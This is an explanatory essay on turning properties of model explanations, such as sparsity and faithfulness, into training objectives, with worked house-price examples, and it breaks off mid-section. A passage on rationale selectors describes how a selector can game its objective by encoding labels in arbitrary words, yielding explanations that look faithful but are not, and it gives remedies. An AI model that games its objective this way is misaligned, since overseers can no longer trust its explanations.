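# Training for Explanations People Can Use: Turning Properties Such as Sparsity into Computable Objectives

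## What it means to train for a property of an explanation

Interpretability research, or explainable AI, develops ways to show people how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. People mostly want these explanations when the model's training objective leaves out something they care about. For example, a lender cannot list every form of unfair treatment in advance, and an engineer cannot test a self-driving car on every road. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) attribute the need for explanations to this kind of incompleteness, since a person who can follow the model's reasoning can check the part of the problem that nobody formalised.

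People also want the explanations themselves to be short, faithful to what the model computes, or stable between similar cases. Most explanation methods encourage these properties only through their design. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model around one input, and SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients (how fast the output changes with each input feature) over nearby inputs. In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers almost never optimise the explanation itself for the property they want. Training for a property does this by expressing the property as a number, which an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts parameters during training) then improves.

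People ask for explanations because part of their problem is hard to express as a formula, but training requires a formula for how good the explanation is.

### From a wish to a decision

A model predicts the sale price of a house from 12 features, such as floor area, number of bathrooms, age of the roof and distance to the nearest station. A seller deciding whether to list her house at the predicted price asks for an explanation that is easy to understand. Turning her request into a computable training objective takes six stages.

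| Stage | The seller's case |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether to list the house at the predicted price |
| Property | Low complexity |
| Metric | The number of features with a nonzero score (L0) |
| Surrogate loss | The sum of the scores' absolute values (L1) |
| Optimised explanation | Scores for floor area, bathrooms and distance to the station; zeros for the other nine features |
| User's decision | She lists at that price, or she doesn't |

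Each step can lose part of what the user needs. The seller said "easy", but if she is worried that the model has ignored her new roof, a complete list would serve her better than a short one. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, compare a loan applicant with a scientist looking for new protein interactions. The applicant will act on the features in the explanation and so needs a list without false entries. The scientist can weed out false entries but cannot recover what the list omits. Users do not always prefer brevity, either. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, cite a case from medicine in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

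Some of a property's meaning is also lost when it is turned into a metric. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort of understanding an explanation, but acknowledge that the computable versions measure some notion of size. A count of features scores "number of bathrooms" the same as "logarithm of plot size over floor area", even though the second is harder to understand. There are also several ways to count. For decision trees, Lage and colleagues compared the number of nodes, the number of features used, the average path length and the average number of distinct features along a path. They found in simulations that the best model by one count could rank far down the list by another. Robustness can also be measured in different ways. One formula takes the largest change in the explanation among nearby inputs and another takes the average, so a single isolated jump can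 greatly affect the first but have little effect on the second.

Training needs a surrogate loss in place of the metric because a count changes in whole units and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Tadesse and colleagues therefore use the L1 sum instead of the L0 count. But the L1 sum also falls when all 12 scores shrink a little and none reaches zero, so the loss can improve while the seller still has 12 scores to read.

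*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general procedure for turning premises about what a given user can understand into formal constraints, which are then built into either the loss or the model's architecture. A loss term works with any model, but even one based on a good surrogate only encourages the property. An architecture can guarantee it for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. For example, a model with three input slots cannot use a fourth feature, however it is trained.

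Training can also worsen any property that the objective leaves out or weights lightly. Suppose each of the nine features with a zero score adds 2,000 dollars to the predicted price of this house. The explanation is short, but it omits 18,000 dollars of the predicted price. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same tension, in which simplifying an explanation removes detail and may make it unfaithful.

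Finally, the seller has to act on what she reads. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment close to her case, using New York apartments and linear models with two or eight features. People predicted the model's output best when they saw the two-feature model with its coefficients visible, but the researchers found no improvement in how closely people followed the model when following it would have helped them.

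### What can serve as an explanation

Subhash and colleagues define an explanation as the information that the model provides to the user, a definition that covers very different kinds of objects. The seller's 12 scores are a feature attribution, which assigns one number to each input feature for one prediction. These scores rank the features but are not enough on their own to compute a new price.

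A short decision tree or a linear formula with a few terms can serve as an explanation. If the tree is itself the model that sets a price, the explanation is necessarily faithful to the model. People also fit small trees to approximate large models, and then the tree's output can differ from the large model's.

When the input is text, such as the agent's description of the house, an explanation can be a selection of passages from it. A fairly direct test of the selection is to replace the rest of the text with neutral filler and check whether the prediction stays the same.

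Neural networks also have internal features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something in the input. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. One entry might be active on phrases about sea views, but a person still has to work out what it responds to. A language model can also write a paragraph explaining the price. This kind of explanation is the easiest to read, but nothing in its form ties it to the computation that produced the price.

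"Sparse" can mean few input features, few branches, few passages or few active dictionary entries. For a written paragraph, it has no obvious meaning beyond length. Doshi-Velez and Kim raised a version of this problem in 2017, when they asked how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes (typical examples that the model bases its predictions on). Sparsity is also not always desirable. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) treat it as usually part of interpretability for tables of data but generally not for photographs, since few people would call an image classifier understandable just because it uses only a few pixels.

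### What the optimiser may change

Most of the work on optimising explanations fits one general objective:

$$\min \; L_{\text{pred}}(f) \;+\; \sum_i \lambda_i \, L_i(E, f)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $E$ is the explanation, $L_{\text{pred}}$ measures prediction error, each $L_i$ is the loss for one property, and the weight $\lambda_i$ sets how much that property counts. Projects differ in which part of this expression the optimiser can change.

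Training with a penalty can change the model itself. Rudin and colleagues describe this as the typical set-up for interpretable machine learning, with a single penalty and optional hard constraints, such as a limit of five features. They warn that its solutions will not necessarily be interpretable enough to use. The simplest example is training a linear price model with an L1 penalty.

Alternatively, the model stays fixed, perhaps because a bank already uses it, and the optimiser changes only the explanation. The prediction loss is then constant and drops out. Tadesse and colleagues do this by choosing the attribution scores that minimise a weighted sum of losses for faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and complexity. One of their faithfulness losses is the squared distance between the scores and the model's gradient at that input. A faithfulness term is necessary because setting all 12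 scores to zero would minimise a complexity penalty alone, whatever the model.

The remaining option is to train a generator, a function that takes any input and returns an explanation of it. A language model that learns to write explanations is a generator. Tadesse and colleagues pose a version of the problem for attributions in which requests arrive one house at a time. Robustness makes this problem hard because the explanation of one house should resemble those of similar houses, which should in turn resemble those of houses similar to them. The method therefore has to account for the whole space of inputs at once.

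The same penalty means different things in these settings. If the L1 term acts on a linear model during training, the seller can conclude from a zero beside "age of roof" that the model doesn't use the roof's age. If the term acts on an explanation of a fixed model, she can conclude only that the explanation omits it, and the model may well be lowering its price estimate by thousands of dollars because of the roof. Someone who sees only the finished list can't distinguish the two cases.

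Rudin and colleagues say that the designer can set the weight on a penalty by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on held-out data, or by asking what balance the user wants. Cross-validation on prediction error involves no user, so the weight it selects can be a poor one for the seller. Using a weight to balance accuracy against a penalty does not imply that accuracy and understanding are opposed. Rudin and colleagues hold that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, especially in very small models, but that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Barbiero and colleagues go further and call the latter trade-off an artefact of model design. Both positions are easier to accept if one does not assume that the sparsity count is what the user asked for.

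### The penalty as a prior

The sum of a loss and a penalty also has a reading in terms of probability. Suppose that the designer favours some models over others before seeing any sales, and expresses this as a prior distribution $p(M)$ over models. The data $X$ enter through the likelihood $p(X \mid M)$, the probability of those sales if model $M$ were right. The most probable model given both is the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, solution, which maximises $p(X \mid M)\,p(M)$. Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns this into

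$$\min_M \; -\log p(X \mid M) \; - \; \log p(M)$$

The first term is a prediction loss and the second is a penalty. Lage and colleagues use this form to describe much of the earlier work on interpretable models, where optimising a property often means placing a prior on models that have it.

For the L1 penalty the prior is a Laplace distribution on each weight, with density proportional to $e^{-b|w|}$. It has a sharp peak at zero, and a larger $b$ makes the peak narrower. With 12 independent weights, $-\log p(M)$ equals $b\sum_j |w_j|$ plus a constant. If actual prices scatter around the linear prediction with normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the likelihood contributes the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, and multiplying through gives

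$$\sum_n (y_n - w^\top x_n)^2 \; + \; 2\sigma^2 b \sum_j |w_j|$$

So the weight on the penalty is $2\sigma^2 b$, which should rise when the data are noisier or when the designer is more confident that most features don't matter. The prior can also differ between features. *Convergence analysis of data augmentation algorithms in Bayesian lasso models* (2025) describes a model with Laplace priors on the coefficients that should be sparse and normal priors on the others. A designer who knows that every seller asks about floor area could give that feature a normal prior so that the L1 penalty doesn't remove it.

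*A Bayesian Lasso based Sparse Learning Model* (2019) credits this reading to Robert Tibshirani's 1996 paper on the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. But using an L1 penalty doesn't commit anyone to believing that house-price weights follow a Laplace distribution. A Laplace distribution is continuous, so it gives no probability to a weight of exactly zero. The zeros come from picking the single highest point of the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data. *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) illustrates this with a simulated regression on 400 data points and ten coefficients, where samples drawn from the posterior are not sparse at all. *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) calls the full posterior "a useless object". According to *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013), the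 same penalised fit can sometimes be the average of a posterior under a quite different prior.

This reading shows that a penalty for interpretability assumes someone knows a formula for $p(M)$ that is high exactly when this user finds the model easy. Lage and colleagues doubted that anyone did, so they estimated $p(M)$ from people's response times instead. The idea also applies to explanations of a fixed model. Tadesse and colleagues show that optimising for faithfulness, robustness and smoothness together is equivalent to Gaussian process regression, a method that puts a prior on whole functions. Their prior favours functions that give similar explanations for similar inputs, and they treat the model's gradients as noisy data.

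### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of evaluating an explanation into three levels, by who takes part and what they do. In functionally-grounded evaluation, no people take part, and the researcher compares methods on a computed proxy, such as the number of nonzero scores. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what change to the input would alter the output. Application-grounded evaluation measures how well real users do the real task, or something near it. For the house-price model, those users would be people selling their houses. The apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were human-grounded, because the participants were laypeople on an online platform with no financial stake in the apartments.

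In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of task. Some require only the explanation, such as checking that an output follows from the input and the stated rule. Others, such as noticing that the system is about to make a mistake, also depend on what the person knows about the world. People ultimately care about the second kind, but these tasks are harder to test because the experimenter has to make sure that all participants start with similar knowledge.

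Most published work relies on formulas and doesn't test explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7%, reported a study with people. The true share is probably higher, because the search found human studies only if the title or abstract mentioned them in certain words. An earlier survey of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, put the share with real users at one in five. Both figures are low for a field whose central claim is about human understanding. Tests in real applications are even rarer, at least for language models. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes them as rare in that field because they take time and each must be designed for its application.

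Training objectives almost have to be formulas, because an optimiser needs a value for its loss at every update, often many thousands of times. Testing an explanation against the seller's purpose takes a real user and a real task, and it yields one outcome, weeks later, that also depends on the market. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept evaluation by formula alone where a method is still immature or where experiments on people would be unethical, but they consider it most appropriate once someone has validated the model class or the penalty with people. For a sparsity penalty, someone should already have shown, on a task like the seller's, that fewer nonzero scores make an explanation easier to use.

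## Writing a property as a term an optimiser can use

To turn a word such as "short" into a term in a training objective, the designer decides which object should have the property, picks a formula for it, and checks whether an optimiser can use that formula. If not, the designer builds a surrogate loss. Finally, the designer chooses whether to penalise bad values of the property or rule them out with a hard limit.

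### Which object should be short

A lender who wants short explanations of loan decisions could put an L1 penalty on the model's weights, so that the model uses few features overall. But an applicant wants an explanation of the decision on her own application, and that can be short even if the model uses many features. If she has no credit history and this alone outweighs everything in her favour, one feature explains the refusal.

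Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, define a metric for this, the Sparse Explanation Value. They start with a reference applicant who has typical values for every feature and whom the model rates low risk. They then count the fewest values they must replace with the real applicant's to make the model predict high risk. They also count in the opposite direction, starting with the real applicant and replacing values with typical ones.

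On census data, where the models predict people's income bracket, logistic regression with an L1 penalty set about 88% of its coefficients to zero and needed 1.95 replacements on average. With an L2 penalty (the sum of squared weights), it had almost no zero coefficients and needed 2.30. The extra zeros therefore shortened the average explanation by about a third of a feature. Models trained on explanation length itself had no zero coefficients, and one replacement was enough for every person.

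That training needed a surrogate, because with $p$ features there are $2^p$ combinations of replacements to search. The surrogate considers only single replacements:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\Big(\max_j \; g\big(\tilde{x}^{(j)}_i\big),\; T\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of people who receive the positive prediction, $g$ is the model's predicted probability, $\tilde{x}^{(j)}_i$ is the reference person with feature $j$ taken from person $i$, and $T$ is the decision threshold, usually 0.5. Because of the cap at $T$, pushing a prediction far past the threshold does not reduce the loss further. On its own, this loss has a trivial solution in which the model gives the reference person the positive prediction too, so the count falls to zero for everybody. Sun and colleagues prevent this with a second term that penalises a high score for the reference person.

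The number of replacements also depends on the starting point. For the L2-penalised model on German credit data, only one replacement was enough to turn the typical applicant from low-risk to high-risk, but turning a high-risk applicant into a low-risk one took 1.74 on average. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the count that starts from her own application.

### One name, several formulas

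Once the object is settled, the designer needs a formula, and there are many in the literature. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) covers 362 publications that introduce or use metrics computed without human participants. It sorts the metrics into 41 groups and organises these under seven desired qualities, including parsimony, fidelity and continuity.

A property's name does not reliably identify its formula. Subhash and colleagues note that one paper may use "robustness" for what another calls "stability" or even "fidelity". "Completeness" has at least two meanings in their survey. In some papers, attribution scores are complete if they add up exactly to the change in the model's output. In another, a set of concepts is complete if it is enough to reproduce the model's predictions.

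Different formulas for the same property can also rank explanations differently. Complexity, for example, can be measured by counting nonzero scores or by entropy, which depends on how evenly the total is spread. If $p_i$ is the size of score $i$ divided by the summed sizes of all the scores, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. Suppose one explanation of a house price gives floor area a score of 10 and the other 11 features 0.1 each. Another gives floor area and bathrooms 5 each and everything else zero. By count, the second is far simpler, with 2 nonzero scores against 12. By entropy, the first is simpler, at 0.56 against 0.69, because floor area accounts for nine-tenths of its total. A seller who reads every line would probably find the second simpler, while one who looks only at the longest bar in a chart might find the first simpler. Subhash and colleagues call the entropy formula computationally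 convenient but are unsure whether it matches how people think of complexity.

Another formula, effective complexity, depends on the model. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features one must keep to hold the expected error below a chosen tolerance. A short list with a bad ranking therefore scores as complex, so the formula partly measures faithfulness.

Faithfulness itself can mean even more things. Two common tests use the features that the explanation ranks highest. For sufficiency, the prediction should stay the same when a neutral baseline replaces all the other features. For comprehensiveness, it should change when the baseline replaces the top features instead. Suppose a model adds 20,000 dollars to the predicted price of any house with off-street parking, which can be a garage or a driveway. One house has both, but the explanation for its parking premium names only the garage.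 The explanation passes the sufficiency test perfectly, because keeping only the garage preserves the premium. It fails the comprehensiveness test completely, because the house still has a driveway when the garage is removed, so the prediction doesn't change. Both results also depend on the choice of baseline.

Other faithfulness formulas use the scores' values as well as their ranking. Infidelity measures the average squared difference between the output change that the scores predict for a nearby input and the model's actual change. LIME's explanations are optimal for this formula, according to Subhash and colleagues, so comparisons using it will tend to favour LIME. A stricter formula requires the scores in every subset of a given size to add up exactly to the effect of removing that subset. Only a model that is linear between the input and the baseline can satisfy it.

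The choice of formula also determines how hard a property is to optimise. For robustness, the average change in the explanation across nearby inputs is easy to estimate without systematic error from a few randomly drawn neighbours. The largest change requires a search for the worst neighbour. A third formula divides each change by the distance between the two inputs and takes the largest ratio. Limiting this ratio rules out sudden jumps that a limit on the largest change would permit. For very small distances, the ratio approaches the size of the explanation's gradient, so an optimiser can use it if the explanation is differentiable.

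All three formulas give a perfect score to an explanation that never changes, even when the prediction flips. Subhash and colleagues therefore advise maximising robustness subject to a constraint on faithfulness.

### What an L1 penalty does to three scores

Sparsity shows in a few lines of arithmetic what a surrogate gives and what it takes. Suppose that a fixed model's gradients for floor area, bathrooms and plot size at one house are $g = (3, 1, 0.4)$, in some common unit. The designer wants scores $e$ that stay close to the gradients and are also sparse, so the optimiser minimises

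$$\sum_j (e_j - g_j)^2 \; + \; \sum_j |e_j|$$

Each score can be optimised separately. For a positive score, the slope of the objective is $2(e_j - g_j) + 1$, which is zero at $e_j = g_j - 0.5$. This gives 2.5 for floor area and 0.5 for bathrooms. For plot size, the formula gives $-0.1$, so the slope is positive for every score above zero and the best value is exactly zero. The solution is $(2.5, 0.5, 0)$. A squared penalty of the same weight would halve every score, giving $(1.5, 0.5, 0.2)$, and set none of them to zero.

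The L1 solution has a squared error of $0.25 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.66$, about three-quarters of which comes from shrinking the two scores it kept. Keeping the same two features at full size gives $(3, 1, 0)$, with an error of 0.16. Both explanations have two features, so a seller would find them equally short. The optimiser selects the less faithful one because its total is $0.66 + 3 = 3.66$, against $0.16 + 4 = 4.16$ for the full-size scores.

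Shrinkage also distorts comparisons between features. Floor area's gradient in the model is three times that of bathrooms, but its score in the explanation is five times as large. A seller deciding whether to add a bathroom would therefore underestimate how much it matters. One fix is to use the penalty only to select features, then refit their scores without it.

A different problem appears when two features carry the same information. Suppose a linear price model receives floor area twice, once from the agent and once from the land registry, and the two figures always agree. If the best total weight on floor area is 2, the model can use $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$, $(1, 1)$ or any other nonnegative split. All of these give the same predictions and the same L1 norm, so the objective doesn't favour any of them. The version the seller sees depends on the software or on tiny differences in the data,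 and it could change the next time someone trains the model. Penalising the number of nonzero weights would exclude $(1, 1)$ but leave $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ tied. Adding a small squared penalty gives a unique answer, the even split, but this makes the explanation longer because it shows both features.

If the registry recorded the area in square feet and the agent in square metres, the L1 penalty would break the tie in favour of the registry just because of the units. Numbers in square feet are almost 11 times larger, so a weight almost 11 times smaller has the same effect and gets a smaller penalty. This is why people usually put features on a common scale before applying the penalty.

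### A penalty or a hard limit

For a single house, an L1 penalty and a limit on the L1 norm can give identical results. The penalty's solution $(2.5, 0.5, 0)$ has a norm of 3, and it is also the closest explanation to $g$ with a norm of 3 or less. The two methods differ when the designer applies one fixed setting to many houses.

Take a more expensive district, where the same model has gradients of $(6, 2, 0.8)$.

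| Setting | First house | Expensive house |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty with weight 1 | (2.5, 0.5, 0) | (5.5, 1.5, 0.3) |
| L1 norm of at most 3 | (2.5, 0.5, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| At most two nonzero scores | (3, 1, 0) | (6, 2, 0) |

With the penalty, the second seller gets a longer explanation because her house costs more. Pricing the first house in a currency worth half as much would lengthen its explanation too. Only the limit on the count guarantees both sellers a list of at most two features. It also avoids shrinkage. The solution is easy to find in this example, by keeping the two features with the largest gradients, but when features interact, an exact search may have to try every pair.

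Penalising the number of features in an explanation can rule out some lengths at every penalty weight. Suppose a price depends on plot area and the model receives width and depth separately. The explanation's error is 10 with neither feature, 9 with one and 1 with both. If each feature adds a penalty of $\mu$, one feature scores better than none only when $\mu$ is below 1, and better than two only when $\mu$ is above 8, so no penalty weight produces a one-feature explanation. Limiting the explanation to one feature does produce one, but with an error of 9, the seller may be better off without it.

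The designer can instead look for the shortest explanation whose error stays below a tolerance. Effective complexity has this form, and so does the Sparse Explanation Value, which requires the prediction to flip. This form suits cases where a wrong explanation is worse than a long one.

Limits can also exclude particular features. Sun and colleagues barred sex and age, which nobody can act on, from explanations of a model that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Before they trained for the restricted metric, 34% of the high-risk predictions had no explanation because no change to the permitted features could flip them. Training cut that share to about 3% and the average explanation length from 3.20 features to 1.28, while accuracy fell from 68% to 65%. The model can still use age, and an auditor looking for age discrimination would want explanations to include it.

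A visual counterfactual is an edited version of an image that a classifier assigns to a different class. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) write the usual search for one as minimising the size of the edit, subject to the constraints that the class changes and the image remains plausible. They argue that the smallest edit is often the wrong target. For a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a clear change to the mouth is easier to understand than a faint change to many unrelated pixels.

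The choice of distance determines whether the optimiser prefers a concentrated edit or a spread-out one. Changing one pixel by 1 and changing 100 pixels by 0.1 both have a squared size of 1, but their L1 sizes are 1 and 10, so an L1 penalty favours the concentrated edit. Because the penalty only discourages stray changes, Bender and colleagues also reset some regions of the image to their original pixels. They do this at every step of the search, rather than once at the end as an earlier method did, because a final reset can make the edit sparse at the expense of the other properties.

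### A property with no gradient

L1 is a convenient surrogate for sparsity because sparsity is a property of a list of numbers, such as a model's weights, and L1 can be computed directly from those numbers. Whether someone can follow a neural network's decisions as a short series of yes-or-no questions depends on the network's behaviour, which no simple function of the weights measures. For example, a network with thousands of nonzero weights can still behave like a small decision tree.

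*Beyond Sparsity* (2017) introduced tree regularisation, which penalises the size of that tree. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), the researchers record the network's yes-or-no predictions on a reference set of training inputs and fit a decision tree that reproduces them accurately. They measure the tree's size by its average path length, which is the mean number of decisions an input passes through before reaching an answer. If half the inputs need two decisions and the other half need four, the average is three. They keep the tree's accuracy setting fixed so that the network cannot get a low penalty from a tree that imitates it badly.

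The optimiser can't use this number directly. Fitting a tree involves discrete choices about which feature to split on, so the path length has no gradient with respect to the network's weights. *Beyond Sparsity* therefore trains a second model, which takes the main network's weights $W$ and predicts the average path length. This predictor, $\hat{\Omega}(W)$, is differentiable, and the main network minimises

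$$L_{\text{pred}}(W) \; + \; \lambda \, \hat{\Omega}(W)$$

The predictor needs examples of weights paired with their true path lengths, but each training step of the main network supplies only one. The researchers get more by drawing random weights and measuring the resulting trees, and by training unpenalised networks from several random starts. They can train the predictor alongside the main network and keep giving it new examples.

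This last feature matters because training favours weights for which the predicted path length is too low, which would reduce the loss while the real tree stayed large. In the experiments, the predicted path length tracked the true one during training. This is the right thing to check, but it covers only those networks and does not test how well path length reflects ease of understanding.

An average can also hide a bad experience for some users. If 90% of inputs need one decision and 10% need 21, the average is again three. A designer who cares about the worst case could use the same method to penalise the longest path, since the predictor can learn any measurable quantity. The measurement covers only the reference inputs, so the tree may be a poor guide to unusual cases.

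### Selecting words, and how the selector can cheat

For explanations that are selections from a text, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, describe a common approach when nobody has marked the right passages: train a model to select the parts that best support the task. They trace it to Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, whose *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) uses two networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks words, and a predictor sees only those words and predicts the label. If $z_t$ is 1 when the selector picks word $t$ and 0 otherwise, the penalty on a selection is

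$$\lambda_1 \sum_t z_t \; + \; \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first sum counts the selected words. The second counts the switches between selected and unselected words, so it discourages fragments. Six neighbouring words in the middle of a text produce two switches, while six scattered words produce twelve.

This design does not guarantee faithfulness, even though the predictor sees only the selected words. The selector sees the full text, and the training objective rewards it only for helping the predictor within the limits on length and fragmentation. Suppose the task is to predict from an agent's description whether a house will sell above or below its asking price. The selector could work out the answer from the full text, then select "the" for "above" and "a" for "below", and the predictor would soon learn this code. Accuracy would be high and the explanation would be a single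 word, but that word would have nothing to do with why the house sold above or below that price.

The penalties favour this failure because one arbitrary word is enough to encode which of two labels to predict, while the real evidence might take a full sentence. A sufficiency test doesn't catch the code either, because the prediction stays the same when the predictor receives only the selected word. The code words can also look plausible. If the selector used "kitchen" and "garden" instead, a reader might invent a reason why kitchens raise prices.

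One remedy is to have a separate model predict the label from the words the selector left out, and to penalise the selector if that model succeeds, since the real evidence may still be among those words. Another is to make the same model predict from the full text as well, which makes it harder for words to acquire a meaning that only the selector and the model share. The selector can also learn from passages that people have marked as the right ones.

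Penalising a remainder that is still predictive conflicts with keeping the explanation short when a text contains the same evidence twice, as with the house that has both a garage and a driveway. The selector then has to include every piece of evidence to satisfy the penalty.

### Training on faithfulness, consistency and confidence

Atanasova and colleagues used all three remedies in one system, which predicts a label and selects whole sentences as the explanation. They added training terms for three properties and measured the effect of each.

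Their faithfulness term scores a selection using two new predictions, one from the selected sentences and one from the rest. The reward rises when the prediction from the selected sentences matches the original prediction, and falls when the prediction from the rest matches it. It also falls as the share of selected sentences moves away from a target, so the system gains nothing by selecting almost no text. Selecting a sentence is a yes-or-no choice with no gradient, so the researchers use REINFORCE, an algorithm that tries random selections and makes those with high rewards more likely.

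For data consistency, they hide a few random words and penalise the absolute change in the sentence scores. This L1 form serves a different purpose here than in a sparsity penalty. Hiding a crucial word should change the explanation a lot, and a squared penalty would penalise those rare large changes too heavily. The third term, confidence indication, rewards explanations whose sentence scores can be used in a simple linear formula to recover the model's confidence in its answer.

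They tested the system on three datasets: FEVER (checking a claim against a document), MultiRC (judging an answer to a question about a passage) and Movies (telling whether a long review is positive). Human annotators had marked the relevant sentences in all three. The table shows how well the explanations agreed with those annotations, as an F1 score out of 100. F1 combines the share of selected sentences that the annotators had marked with the share of marked sentences that the system selected.

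| Training signal for the explanation | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | 93.9 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| Annotations and faithfulness | 93.3 | 78.6 | 74.9 |
| Annotations and data consistency | 94.4 | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| Annotations and confidence indication | 93.8 | 78.1 | 74.3 |
| Annotations and all three | 94.3 | 79.6 | 74.4 |
| No annotations | 56.1 | 34.8 | 50.0 |
| No annotations, all three properties | 57.3 | 37.4 | 63.6 |

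The gains on top of human annotations are small. According to the paper's text, data consistency adds up to 2.5 points on this measure, but the results show at most 1.1. Label prediction improved more in one case, on Movies, where data consistency raised the F1 score from 87.4 to 90.0. On FEVER, faithfulness training lowered the share of cases with both the right label and a full explanation from 80.1% to 75.4%.

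The properties improved, which Atanasova and colleagues treat as a control, since the system trained on them. On FEVER, the selected sentences alone preserved the prediction in 97.4% of cases, up from 85.1%. But the unselected sentences alone also preserved it in 83.6% of cases, only slightly down from 85.1%. The researchers suggest that the documents contain several valid pieces of evidence, or that the model relies on accidental patterns. Some of their results support the second explanation. A model that saw only the claim, without any evidence, still reached an F1 score of 75.6 on FEVER, against 89.3 with the whole input. If the model's answer hardly depends on the document, no selection from the document can fully explain it.

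The three properties were a weak substitute for annotations. They raised agreement with the annotators by more than 13 points on Movies but by only one to three points on the other two datasets. Training for a single property sometimes lowered agreement, as when faithfulness alone reduced it on MultiRC from 34.8 to 24.4. This doesn't prove that the explanations described the model less accurately. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that faithfulness and plausibility to people do not necessarily go together, and a faithful explanation of a model that uses the wrong sentences should disagree with the annotators. A designer who wants the model to use the right evidence has to train for that as well.

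### Training attention to serve as an explanation

Later work applies the same idea to a language model's attention weights, which set how strongly the model draws on each token (a word or part of one) as it processes a text. Researchers often display these weights as an explanation, though others have questioned how faithful they are. In *IvRA*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024) train the model to produce better explanations. Their method learns how to combine attention across the model's layers into one score per token, and adds loss terms for sufficiency, comprehensiveness, consistency and simulatability.

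Xie and colleagues also compared two ways of turning raw numbers into attention scores. Softmax gives every token a positive score, while sparsemax can give exact zeros, so the sparsity comes from the architecture and needs no penalty. On film reviews, sparsemax did better on sufficiency, where keeping only the top-scoring tokens lowered the model's confidence by 0.04 on average, against 0.13 with softmax. Softmax did better on comprehensiveness, where removing the top tokens lowered confidence by 0.32, against 0.27 with sparsemax. The ordering was the same on their other two tasks. So sparsity improved one measure of faithfulness and worsened another, much as one would expect from the garage and driveway example.

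Their simulatability term replaces the person with a second language model, the student, which learns to predict the main model's outputs with help from its explanations. On film reviews, the student matched 94.4% of the outputs with explanations from the sparsemax version and 91.1% with explanations from ordinary averaged attention, a difference about the size of the reported errors. A student network can also use patterns that no human reader would notice, so the result is weak evidence about people.

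Training for consistency lowered accuracy the most, from 95.4% to 87.6% on film reviews and from 89.9% to 79.5% on question answering. Training for sufficiency lowered it by half a point or less on both. Atanasova and colleagues found that consistency helped, but their term measures something different. They compared each text with a copy of itself that had a few words missing, whereas Xie and colleagues compare explanations of different texts and give more weight to pairs that the model represents in similar ways. The model can represent two reviews in similar ways even when their verdicts depend on different words, and the loss then pushes their explanations together when they should differ.

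Models trained on several properties at once scored lower on each property than models trained on that property alone, and the consistency term lowered the other scores most. Sufficiency and simulatability lowered each other's scores least, probably because short explanations improve both. Which terms are combined therefore matters as much as how they are weighted.

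## Choosing the properties a task needs and setting their weights

A designer who has a formula for each property still has to decide which properties the task needs and how much weight to give each one. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues tested which properties help people with particular tasks. Property Optimized Explanations (POE), a method by Tadesse and colleagues, computes the best explanation for a given set of property weights. Neither study tested numerical weights on people, so a designer who knows that a task needs faithfulness still can't learn from them how much weight to give it.

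### Three tasks and four kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank uses a model to recommend whether to grant loans. A compliance officer checking for illegal use of gender needs every detail, however small. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change may prefer to see only the main factors. Nofshin and colleagues turned needs like these into three tasks:

- Forbidden features: decide whether the model used a feature that the rules exclude.
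- Counterfactual simulation: decide whether the output will rise or fall if one input changes.
- Forward simulation: predict the output from the input and the explanation.

They wanted explanations that had one chosen property and were otherwise as faithful as possible:

$$\min_w \; \text{faithfulness loss}(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{property loss}(w) = 0$$

Here $w$ is the list of attribution scores, and the faithfulness loss measures how badly the weighted sum $w^\top x$ reproduces the model's output near the input.

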